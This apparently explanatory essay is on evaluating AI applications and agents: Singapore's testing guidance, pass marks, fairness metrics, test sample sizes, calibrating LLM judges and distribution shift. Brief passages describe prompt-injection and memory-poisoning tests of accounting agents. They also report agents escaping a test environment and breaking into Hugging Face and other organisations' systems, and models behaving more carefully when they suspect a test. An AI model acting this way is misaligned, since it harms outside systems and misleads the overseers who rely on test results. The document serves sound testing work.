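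Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of completing a ten-step task without error is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The real figure may be higher if the agent notices and corrects its mistakes, or lower if one mistake causes others. Speakers at an industry event summarised by the AI Verify Foundation gave a similar warning. They saw benchmarks as more useful for testing an agent's components than for testing its final use, and recommended logging every action from the first day.

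Hostile instructions in documents are more dangerous for agents than for chatbots, because a chatbot that follows them may write something false, while an agent may run an attacker's program. The Singapore government and Google ran a separate trial of agents, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* names this type of attack as the trial's most prominent cybersecurity risk. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that the model's default filters interrupted a safety test in the trial by blocking some of the prompts. If a tester counted blocked prompts as successes for the agent, the score would be too high for any version with different filters.

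One of the new Sandbox cases involved Earlybird's agents, which read invoices and receipts, write entries in a company's accounts and match them to bank transactions. The agents remember earlier matches and reuse them without a new analysis. This saves time on regular items such as payroll, but the agents may repeat a wrong match if it gets into their memory.

The testing firm Knovel Engineering used about 100 financial documents to test an accounting and reporting system. It blurred, rotated and compressed some of them to imitate poor phone photos and scans. It also planted hostile instructions in documents and checked whether they affected the system's later work. The AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* reports that the system extracted and matched information reliably and kept isolated attacks from spreading beyond the document they were planted in.

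The results of the memory tests are much vaguer. The case study concludes that they highlighted the importance of safeguards and human oversight, but it gives no failure rates, so a reader can't tell whether any attack on the memory worked. The project took Knovel 25 days and Earlybird 3. If those were eight-hour days, the total was about 220 hours, compared with 50 to 100 for many of the pilot cases.

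IMDA's starter kit for testing agents, from October 2026, covers everything an agent does during a task, including its reasoning. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* lists the kit's four steps: companies identify risks, design realistic tests, analyse the logs, and keep monitoring and re-testing. They check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided, whether it respected its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked. More than 20 companies that deploy or test AI contributed to the kit, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, according to The Straits Times. National AI safety institutes had held a joint exercise in agent testing the year before.

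To test the shop's refund agent, a tester could set up a copy of the payment system with invented customers, request refunds above and below the limit, and hide a hostile instruction in one customer's message. A short script could then search the logs for payments over a customer's limit and for access to other customers' records. These logs are stronger evidence here than the agent's written reasoning, which may leave out something that influenced its decision.

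Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证* reports that the kit asks for tests that are close to actual use and keep potential harm to a minimum. These aims can conflict, because a realistic test can cause real harm. In a copy of the shop with invented customers and no real money, a mistake does no harm, but the agent never encounters the messy records and impatient replies of the real shop.

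### When a test differs from real use

Isolation can also fail. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into the AI software repository Hugging Face to complete a task. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Because an agent's actions in a test can harm people or organisations outside it, testers need to check the isolation themselves before they start.

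The UK AI Security Institute has found that models sometimes suspect they are being tested. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in use. Testers can remove obvious clues, such as customers called "Test User 1", and compare the agent's test logs with its logs from the first weeks of real use.

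## Choosing metrics, pass marks and the number of test cases

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what the application is for, since a hospital's chatbot must make fewer errors than an IT helpdesk's. IMDA therefore rejects a universal baseline in its Starter Kit and leaves each organisation to set its own pass marks.

### Setting a pass mark

IMDA advises companies to choose the pass mark before they run the test, so that they can't change it to fit the score. They may revise it afterwards if they document the evidence. A company might raise the mark if the failures are worse than expected, or lower it if a later safeguard catches most of them.

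For failures that could cause severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends non-negotiable limits, which it calls hard gates. On a benchmark designed to elicit illegal content, for example, the limit should be zero failures. Where no absolute limit makes sense, IMDA suggests comparing the application with the people who used to do the job, similar products, the underlying model or the previous version. A hospital that wants its chatbot to match its nurses has to give the nurses the same questions. Comparing the chatbot with its previous version is easier, but the new version can pass with the same faults as the old one.

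Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines an overall score with a fixed limit on serious failures. It has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so an application could give 80 unsafe responses to the full set and still pass. Its developer, GovTech, reasons that most users won't try sophisticated attacks and that no application can resist all of them. But a single failure in a high-stakes category, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score. If two chatbots both scored 96%, one that gave 64 mildly embarrassing answers could pass, while one that recommended a dangerous dose of medicine in any of its 64 failures would need investigation.

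### What a metric counts

Two testers can use the same name for different metrics and reach opposite verdicts. "Faithfulness", for example, can mean the share of claims that the source documents support, or the share that they don't contradict. Suppose a hospital chatbot's answers contain 100 claims, and the hospital's leaflets support 60 of them, contradict 10 and don't mention the other 30. Faithfulness is 60% under the first definition and 90% under the second, so with a pass mark of 80% the chatbot passes only under the second. A hospital would probably want the stricter definition, but a travel chatbot that adds harmless general tips might only need to avoid contradictions.

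An average score can also hide an error in the most important fact. In the AI Verify Foundation's example from the pilot, a summary of a colonoscopy report, the number of polyps (growths in the bowel) may be a "deal-breaker". If a metric gives equal weight to 20 facts and only the polyp count is wrong, the summary still scores 95%. But under the invented guideline in the previous section, reporting two polyps when there were three would bring the patient back after five years instead of after three. The hospital could fix the metric by failing any summary with the wrong polyp count, however good the rest is.

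IMDA separates precision, the share of an application's claims that are correct, from completeness, the share of the expected information that it provides. If a contract has ten relevant clauses and an application lists eight of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% and its completeness 80%. A user who can ask a follow-up question may not mind, but a lawyer who relies on the list might miss a penalty clause. A summary that copies the whole source would score 100% on both measures but be useless as a summary, so IMDA suggests measuring length as well.

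### Fairness metrics that conflict

Choosing one fairness metric often means giving up another. Suppose a bank's model flags applicants it predicts will default, and the bank refuses everyone flagged. In group A, 50% of applicants would default, and in group B 20% would. These shares are the groups' base rates. In both groups, the model has a precision of 80%, meaning that 80% of the people it flags would default, and a recall of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of those who would default.

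| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would repay, flagged anyway | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Recall | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Judged by precision and recall, the model treats the groups alike. But a group A applicant who would repay is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind this:

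FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR),

where FPR is the false positive rate, *p* the base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the false negative rate, which is 1 minus recall. The formula comes from counting. The share of all applicants whom the model flags correctly is *p*(1 − FNR). Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, which is 0.25 here, and dividing by the share who would repay, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. For group A that is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. As long as the base rates differ, no model can equalise all three measures unless it makes no false alarms or catches nobody.

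Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally precise for both groups. Both were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and recall, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

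AI Verify's toolkit lets a company choose which gap to measure, but it doesn't resolve this conflict. The AI Verify Foundation lists eight parity metrics in version 2.0. They form four pairs, because each rate has a complement. If a model misses 20% of defaulters in one group and 30% in another, it catches 80% and 70%, and the gap is 10 percentage points either way.

| Gap between groups in | AI Verify's two names for it | Who might choose it |
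|---|---|---|
| Actual positives that the model misses | False negative rate, true positive rate | A cancer screening service |
| Actual negatives that the model flags | False positive rate, true negative rate | A lender that refuses flagged applicants |
| Flagged cases that are really negative | False discovery rate, positive predictive value | A bank that freezes flagged accounts without review |
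| Unflagged cases that are really positive | False omission rate, negative predictive value | A clinic that sends unflagged patients home |

A lender that wants to treat creditworthy people equally would compare false positive rates, because its false positives are people it predicted would default but who would have repaid. A cancer screening service would more likely compare false negative rates, because missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up test. It might then have to accept unequal precision, meaning that the share of referred people who have cancer differs between groups. Suppose 1% of one age group and 0.2% of another have cancer, and in both groups the service catches 80% of cancers and wrongly refers 5% of healthy people. About 14% of the people it refers in the first group would have cancer, compared with about 3% in the second.

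The choice of metric also depends on whether a person reviews the output. For a hiring tool that aims not to miss good candidates, IMDA suggests comparing true positive rates if a person checks the recommendations, and precision if nobody does. A report also has to define "positive". If the bank counts an approved loan as the positive outcome, wrongly refusing a good applicant is a false negative, and the lender's metric has a different name. The AI Verify Foundation's guide to choosing a metric swaps the definitions of the false negative and false positive rates, but IMDA's formulas are correct.

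The company still has to decide how large a gap it will accept. One possible limit is the US four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the reference group's may indicate bias and deserves a closer look. The invented hiring tool in the previous section, with a ratio of 0.67 for women in group A, falls below that limit. However, the rule compares only selection rates, without accounting for who was qualified.

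### How many test cases are enough

The pilot report includes a claim that catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts per risk category. This figure, which is far too low, comes from a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, and IMDA repeats it in the Starter Kit.

If each prompt independently has a probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.0001, this gives:

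| Prompts | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |
| 92,000 | 99.99% |

At the 0.01% failure rate the article assumes, a tester who runs 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The true rate would have to be about 0.09%, nine times as high, for the tester to be 99.99% confident of seeing at least one.

By the same formula, a clean result on a small test proves little. If a tester sees no failures in *n* prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which works because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is close to 0.05. IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. Zero failures is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6% after 50 prompts and about 1.5% after 200. A chatbot that passed all 200 prompts and then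 held 10,000 conversations a week could still fail in about 150 of them.

A 50-prompt test is good at finding common faults, and will almost certainly find one that occurs on 10% of prompts. But a requirement of zero failures is much weaker with 50 prompts than with 5,000, so a report should always give the number of prompts. Reports of Moonshot's letter grades should give it too, because the AI Verify Foundation's instructions let the user choose how many prompts to run.

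Small tests also give unreliable results near the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 95% and an application's true rate of safe responses is 93%. It has about a one-in-six chance of passing a 200-prompt test, but less than a 1% chance with 1,600 prompts. A company that wants 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95% can allow only 4 failures in 200 prompts, so the application has to score at least 98%.

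Comparisons between versions need even more cases. A tester needs about 2,200 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 93%, if the two sets are independent. Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce that number. A company that checks 200 prompts and sees no significant change has very little evidence that its update was harmless.

Fairness tests are the first to run short of test cases, because each rate is calculated from only part of the data. AI Verify's FAQs recommend 100 test cases. If these are split evenly between two groups, and 20% of the people in one group default, that group contains only 10 defaulters. If the model identifies 8 of them, its true recall for that group could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

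All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but prompts generated by software often aren't. If a tester takes 100 questions and has a language model reword each one 100 times, a chatbot that gets one version of a question wrong will probably get other versions wrong too. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of prompts, *m* is the number of versions per question and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. Even if *ρ* is only 0.1, those 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 900 independent ones. Similarly, repeating the same 50 prompts ten times shows how much the answers vary from run to run, which IMDA recommends checking, but it can't reveal failures on questions outside those 50.

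### When the judge makes mistakes

So far, each calculation has assumed that the evaluator recognises every failure. Most testers in the pilot used LLM judges, which make mistakes in both directions. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it lets through. The failure rate that it reports is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

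The first term counts real failures and the second counts false alarms. Suppose a company uses one judge on two applications, and the judge handles the first application's subject much better than the second's.

| | Application 1 | Application 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 5% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Real failures flagged, as a share of all answers | 4.5% | 8% |
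| False alarms, as a share of all answers | 4.75% | 0.8% |
| Reported failure rate | 9.25% | 8.8% |

If the company accepts a failure rate of up to 9%, it will reject the first application and accept the second, even though the second fails four times as often. More test cases won't help, because the reported rates will just get closer to the same wrong numbers.

Recent measurements suggest that judges do vary this much. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested a judge that looked for violations, such as breaches of confidentiality, by AI agents with memory. The judge often flagged normal professional work on two synthetic datasets but rarely did so on the third, Enron. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge was stricter than the humans and sometimes rejected answers that were correct but not specific enough. The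 table gives approximate rates calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Judge and data | True failure rate | Reported rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, Medical | 25% | 38% | 100% | 83% |
| Same judge, Registrar | 21% | 43% | 96% | 71% |
| Same judge, Enron | 10% | 11% | 100% | 99% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 28% | 38% | 97% | 85% |

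The judge's reported rate was higher for the Registrar data than for the Medical data, although the true rate was slightly lower. Someone who had checked the judge only on the Enron data would have trusted it far too much on the other two datasets.

These judges raised too many alarms, but three judges in *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers. One of them, Fanar, missed about 14 violations for every false alarm with one prompt and 20 with another. Adding examples to the prompt cut the ratio to about 5. Another judge in the study raised false alarms more often than it missed violations, so switching judges or prompts can change a score even when the application's answers stay the same.

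A judge can also do well on one kind of text and badly on another within the same subject. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could stand in for a human reviewer when grading answers to German legal problems. Measured against one expert's grades, it could do so for answers written by people, but not for answers written by language models. A judge that does well when checked on old exam scripts or staff emails may therefore still grade a chatbot's answers badly.

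*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In those that compared LLM judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. Good agreement with experts on note summaries is therefore weak evidence that the same judge can assess treatment advice.

Adding more AI judges may not expose the problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges scored analyses of human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, they agreed with each other much more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average. The study concludes that the judges share a scoring pattern of their own. That is plausible, but the annotators agreed so little that their average is also a noisy standard, and even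 an excellent judge might correlate weakly with it.

### Calibrating a judge against people

The usual remedy is calibration. People label a sample of the application's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the tester uses the labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The tester can then turn the earlier formula round:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

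For the two invented applications, this correction recovers 5% and 20%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, the 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

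A company can also adjust the pass mark instead of the score, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes. If the company will accept a true failure rate of 5%, the limit on the reported rate becomes 9.25% for the first application and about 3% for the second, so the second application clearly fails with its reported rate of 8.8%.

The correction adds uncertainty because the tester has only estimates of the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 answers from each application, and people have labelled 100 real failures and 100 acceptable answers from each to calibrate it. The corrected failure rates are then roughly 5% ± 5 points and 20% ± 8 points. These estimates are precise enough to show that the second application is worse, but not that the first meets a 5% limit.

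Most of the uncertainty about the first application comes from the judge's specificity, since nearly all of the application's answers are acceptable and even a rate of a few false alarms per hundred produces many of them. Labelling 400 acceptable answers instead of 100 would narrow the margin to about 3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten acceptable and ten unacceptable answers first, then using the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most.

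It may be better to skip the judge. If people read 200 randomly chosen answers from each application and the tester counts the failures, the margins are about 3 and 5.5 points, smaller than when the same number of labels is used alongside the judge. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and also found that no corrected estimate beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already a good enough judge to help.

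Rare failures are especially hard for a judge to measure. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that even a judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity improves on human labels alone only when the true failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. Calibration also takes a lot of human reading when failures are rare. At a 5% failure rate, people have to read about 2,000 answers to find 100 real failures. A tester can plant failures to save time, but planted errors may be easier for the judge to detect than natural ones. A judge can still help by picking out suspicious answers for people to read, or by detecting a sudden change after launch.

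The correction stays valid if the failure rate changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. A company can therefore reuse a calibration when its chatbot simply gets better or worse. It should check the calibration before using it on a new subject or kind of text, given how much specificity changed between the Registrar and Enron data.

Human labels contain errors too. Suppose an application gives 100 bad answers. Human reviewers notice 80 of them, and the judge flags 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20. Measured against the human labels, the judge's sensitivity appears to be 90%, but it is actually 72%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for human errors when the human error rates are known, but only if the humans and the judge err independently. In this example they don't, because both miss the same subtle errors.

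The labels must also measure what the judge checks for. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the labels recorded whether an answer repeated one planted false claim, whereas the judges checked for any factual error. People reviewed 25 of the judges' apparent false alarms and found that 22 answers contained some other error, 2 had the wrong label and 1 was unclear. A tester who trusted those labels would have underestimated the judges' specificity.

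Some qualities are too subjective for calibration to give a firm answer. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) had legal experts score 50 simulated mediations. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.34 on the parties' satisfaction and 0.61 on the risk of a lawsuit, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. A company testing a mediation tool could therefore defend a pass mark for lawsuit risk more easily than one for satisfaction.

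## Judging whether a result holds elsewhere: image, tabular and medical models

Even a carefully measured score describes only the kind of cases the tester sampled. When people use a model in another hospital or country, or with another camera, the cases may change, and so may the right answers. Researchers call this distribution shift. They have studied it closely in models that classify images or predict outcomes from tables, because the right answers for those tasks usually become known.

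### Three ways a new use can differ

The simplest difference between applications is in their inputs. An insurer's model might get 2% of routine claims wrong and 20% of complex ones. If 90% of the insurer's claims are routine, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If another insurer uses the same model but only 30% of its claims are routine, the rate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%. That is nearly four times as high, even though the model does equally well on each kind of claim at both insurers.

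The other insurer could have done this sum from just a count of its own claims before buying the model, but only if the test report gave separate error rates for routine and complex claims. The sum also assumes that complex claims are similar at both insurers. If one insurer's complex claims come from car crashes and the other's from shipping accidents, the 20% may not hold either.

Base rates can change too. As with the cancer screening service in the previous section, a larger share of a model's flags are wrong where the outcome is rarer. If a credit model flags 80% of applicants who would default and 10% of those who would repay, two-thirds of its flags are right where 20% of applicants would default, but only 30% where 5% would. Its accuracy rises slightly, from 88% to 89.5%, so the problem would not show in a report that gave only accuracy.

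The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. Self-employed applicants with a certain income might default 5% of the time in one country and 30% in another that has no safety net. A model that approves them all would be wrong in 5% of cases in the first country and 30% in the second, although the application forms look identical. Counting the new applicants doesn't help, because the error rate within the group has changed.

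The technical names for these changes are covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. With *X* for the inputs and *Y* for the outcome, the joint distribution splits in two equivalent ways:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) P(*Y*|*X*) = P(*Y*) P(*X*|*Y*).

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the version on the right suits problems where the outcome causes the inputs. A disease causes symptoms, for example. If the disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, P(*Y*) changes and P(*X*|*Y*) doesn't. But P(*Y*|*X*) also changes, because a patient with a cough is now more likely to have the disease. Researchers may therefore call the same event a change in base rates in one study and a change in the input-output relation in another. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) says that real shifts nearly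 always mix all three kinds in unknown proportions.

### A limit on the error in the new use

The best-known theoretical result on transfer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For models that choose between two answers, and leaving aside an allowance for sampling error, they proved that

error in the new use ≤ error where tested + ½*d* + *λ*.

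The divergence *d* measures only those differences between the old and new inputs that could affect models of the chosen type. For any two such models, the rate at which they disagree with each other may differ between the old inputs and the new ones. *d* is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of models.

A tester can estimate this kind of divergence without knowing any right answers, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the best classifier mislabels a share *a* of the old inputs and a share *b* of the new ones, half the divergence is 1 − *a* − *b*. In the insurance example, the best classifier labels every complex claim "new" and every routine one "old". It mislabels 10% of the old claims and 30% of the new ones, so half the divergence is 60 percentage points.

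The last term, *λ*, is the lowest total error, adding the old use and the new use, that any single model of a given type can achieve. When *λ* is large, no model of that type does well in both uses.

For the insurer, the limit is at least 3.8% + 60% = 63.8%, while the actual error is 14.6%. The limit is so loose because it allows for a model that gets every complex claim wrong. It would do little to help decide whether the model meets a pass mark.

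The limit can also be exact. If the inputs are identical in both places but the right answer is reversed for 30% of cases, *d* is zero. Every model gets each of those cases wrong in one place or the other, so *λ* is at least 30%. If some model is right about all the other cases, *λ* is exactly 30%, and a model with 4% error where tested can have up to 34% error in the new use. It reaches 34% if all its original errors were among the other 70%.

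The inputs cannot reveal this reversal, because they look the same whether or not the answers have changed. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating *λ* therefore usually takes at least some labelled cases from the new use. A bank has reason to worry if its new applicants are easy to tell apart from its old ones, but even if they look the same, it still has to check some outcomes.

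Ben-David and colleagues expected the right answer for the same input to differ little between applications in practice. That assumption is reasonable for spam filters, one of their examples, because people mostly agree on what spam is. It is much less safe for predictions about people's incomes or debts.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The limit is the same for any two models of the same type with equal test error, but they may behave very differently in the new use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with similar test results. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that training starts from, then determine which of these models a company gets.

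Researchers trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on the same data, changing only the random starting point. They tested every copy on ordinary photos from the ImageNet benchmark, on corrupted versions of those photos, and on ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in varied settings.

| Test photos | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
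| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photos. On pixelated photos, most copies would score between about 15% and 24% if their accuracy follows a bell curve. A copy's score on ordinary photos did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones. But these were the most severe corruptions in the benchmark, and the copies might differ less on milder ones.

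A medical example is closer to real use. The researchers made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The copies' results varied more on this camera than on the standard test set, and the difference wasn't explained by the new camera having fewer images (287, against 3,712 in the standard set). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable risk estimates on the four familiar camera types but differed markedly on the new one.

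Their evidence on skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of a classifier varied in accuracy within particular skin types, but chance could explain the variation in three of the four types tested. For the fourth, the p-value was 0.03. With four tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time. The researchers call the finding exploratory.

Underspecification is different from a misleading clue in the data. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks improved its test score, so any well-trained copy would probably use them. An underspecified training process might have produced a copy that works in the new clinic, but the standard test score can't identify it. So if a vendor retrains its model for each customer, a stress test on one customer's copy is weak evidence about the next customer's,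 even when both get the same standard test score.

### Artificial corruptions and new photos

AI Verify's corruption test applies blur, noise and artificial weather to existing photos. Passing it doesn't show that a model will cope with unmodified photos from a new source. The main comparison of the two is *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Given its date, it covers older networks. One of its tests on unmodified photos used ImageNetV2, a set of new photos meant to reproduce the original ImageNet test. People do about equally well on both sets, but the models did worse on the new one.

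A fair comparison has to take account of overall accuracy. In an example from the paper, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the new photos but loses far more. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve through 78 ordinary models to predict accuracy on new photos from accuracy on old ones. They call a model's distance above this curve its effective robustness:

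*ρ* = accuracy on new photos − accuracy predicted from old photos.

They calculated effective robustness for artificial changes in the same way and compared the two. For corruptions, the correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. For gradient-based attacks it was −0.05, so resistance to these attacks was almost useless for predicting how a model would handle the new photos.

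An average over many corruptions is therefore a poor measure of robustness to real changes. A model can score high on corruptions because it is more accurate in general, and general accuracy does tend to carry over. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and blur, predicted robustness better than the average did. But Taori and colleagues did not compare artificial fog with real fog, so the developers of a road camera would still need some photos taken in fog.

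Training on artificial changes sometimes helps with natural ones. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one combination of such training methods put a model 11.2 points above the curve. Models trained to resist attacks were also more consistent across neighbouring video frames than their overall accuracy predicted. On one video test they averaged 6.7 points above the curve, but they were still less accurate than ordinary models because the training had lowered their overall accuracy.

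Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural tests, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

### Why a ranking can hold when an error rate doesn't

The same experiments also provide the best evidence that results transfer. Among ordinary models, accuracy on the old photos predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (*r*² = 1.00) and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95). *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations for satellite images, wildlife photos and several other image tasks. The pattern held across different model designs, training set sizes and training times. It was weaker for some kinds of artificial image corruption and for classifying tissue samples.

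A test result can help a buyer choose between two models even when the scores don't hold elsewhere. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, a larger network called BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on both ImageNet (86% to 76%) and ObjectNet (52% to 26%). Someone who picked BiT from its ImageNet score would therefore have picked the better model for ObjectNet. But a company that required 80% accuracy would have accepted BiT from the same score, then got only 52% on ObjectNet.

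A correlation doesn't depend on the height or steepness of the line. If accuracy in the new use is always 1.2 times the old accuracy minus 40 points, a model that scored 90% in the old use scores 68% in the new one, and a model that scored 80% scores 56%. The correlation is perfect and the ranking is unchanged, but both error rates have more than doubled.

To find the line, testers must run several models on labelled cases from the new use. They can then use the line to predict another model's accuracy without testing it there. For ImageNetV2, such predictions would be very close.

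The pattern is little help in choosing between models with similar ImageNet accuracy. The line runs through models whose accuracies differ widely, from the early AlexNet to the much later EfficientNet. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, whose ImageNet scores were almost the same, the rank correlation between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy was only 0.22. A buyer comparing models within half a point of each other should therefore give little weight to their order.

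### Credit, income and other tabular data

Tabular models show how widely the loss of accuracy can vary. Gardner and colleagues built TableShift, a benchmark of 15 prediction tasks, and tried 19 training methods on it. For each task, they compared accuracy on cases like those used in training with accuracy on a group left out of training. The table gives the losses for a well-tuned standard model on six of the tasks.

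| Prediction | What changes | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Readmission to hospital | Where the patient was admitted from | 5.9 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |

The income model's accuracy hardly changed, but a bank would need to retest the home-equity model before using it for customers at a different risk level. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant loss of accuracy, so the benchmark can't show how often results fail to transfer.

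Methods designed to make models robust narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases but did not close it. The gap shrank mostly because accuracy on familiar cases fell. A vendor that advertises a small gap should therefore report accuracy on both kinds of case.

The loss tended to grow with the change in base rates (a correlation of about 0.7). Accuracy on familiar cases and the change in base rates together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on new cases. This could help a bank, which may know the default rate in a new market from published figures before it has outcomes for its own customers there. But the 99% comes from fitting a formula to the 15 tasks in the benchmark, and the researchers didn't use the formula to predict the loss on a new task.

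*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023) puts more weight on the input-output relation. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested 22 methods with many settings each, mostly on US census data. They split each loss of accuracy into parts with a technique from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023).

In an invented example, a model's error is 10% in the old place and 21% in the new one. The analyst reweights the old cases to match the kinds of people who appear in both places, and the error becomes 12%. Using outcomes from the new place for those same kinds of people raises it to 20%. The remaining percentage point comes from people who are rare or absent in the old data. The changed relation between people's characteristics and their outcomes therefore accounts for 8 of the 11 points, and the changed mix of people for the other 3. The calculation needs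 outcomes from the new place, so it can't predict the rise in error before those outcomes are known.

The next table gives results for eight shifts. The last column is the *R*² between old and new accuracy across models, which would be 1 if the models lay exactly on a line.

| Prediction and shift | Loss (points) | Share due to changed relation | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
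| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

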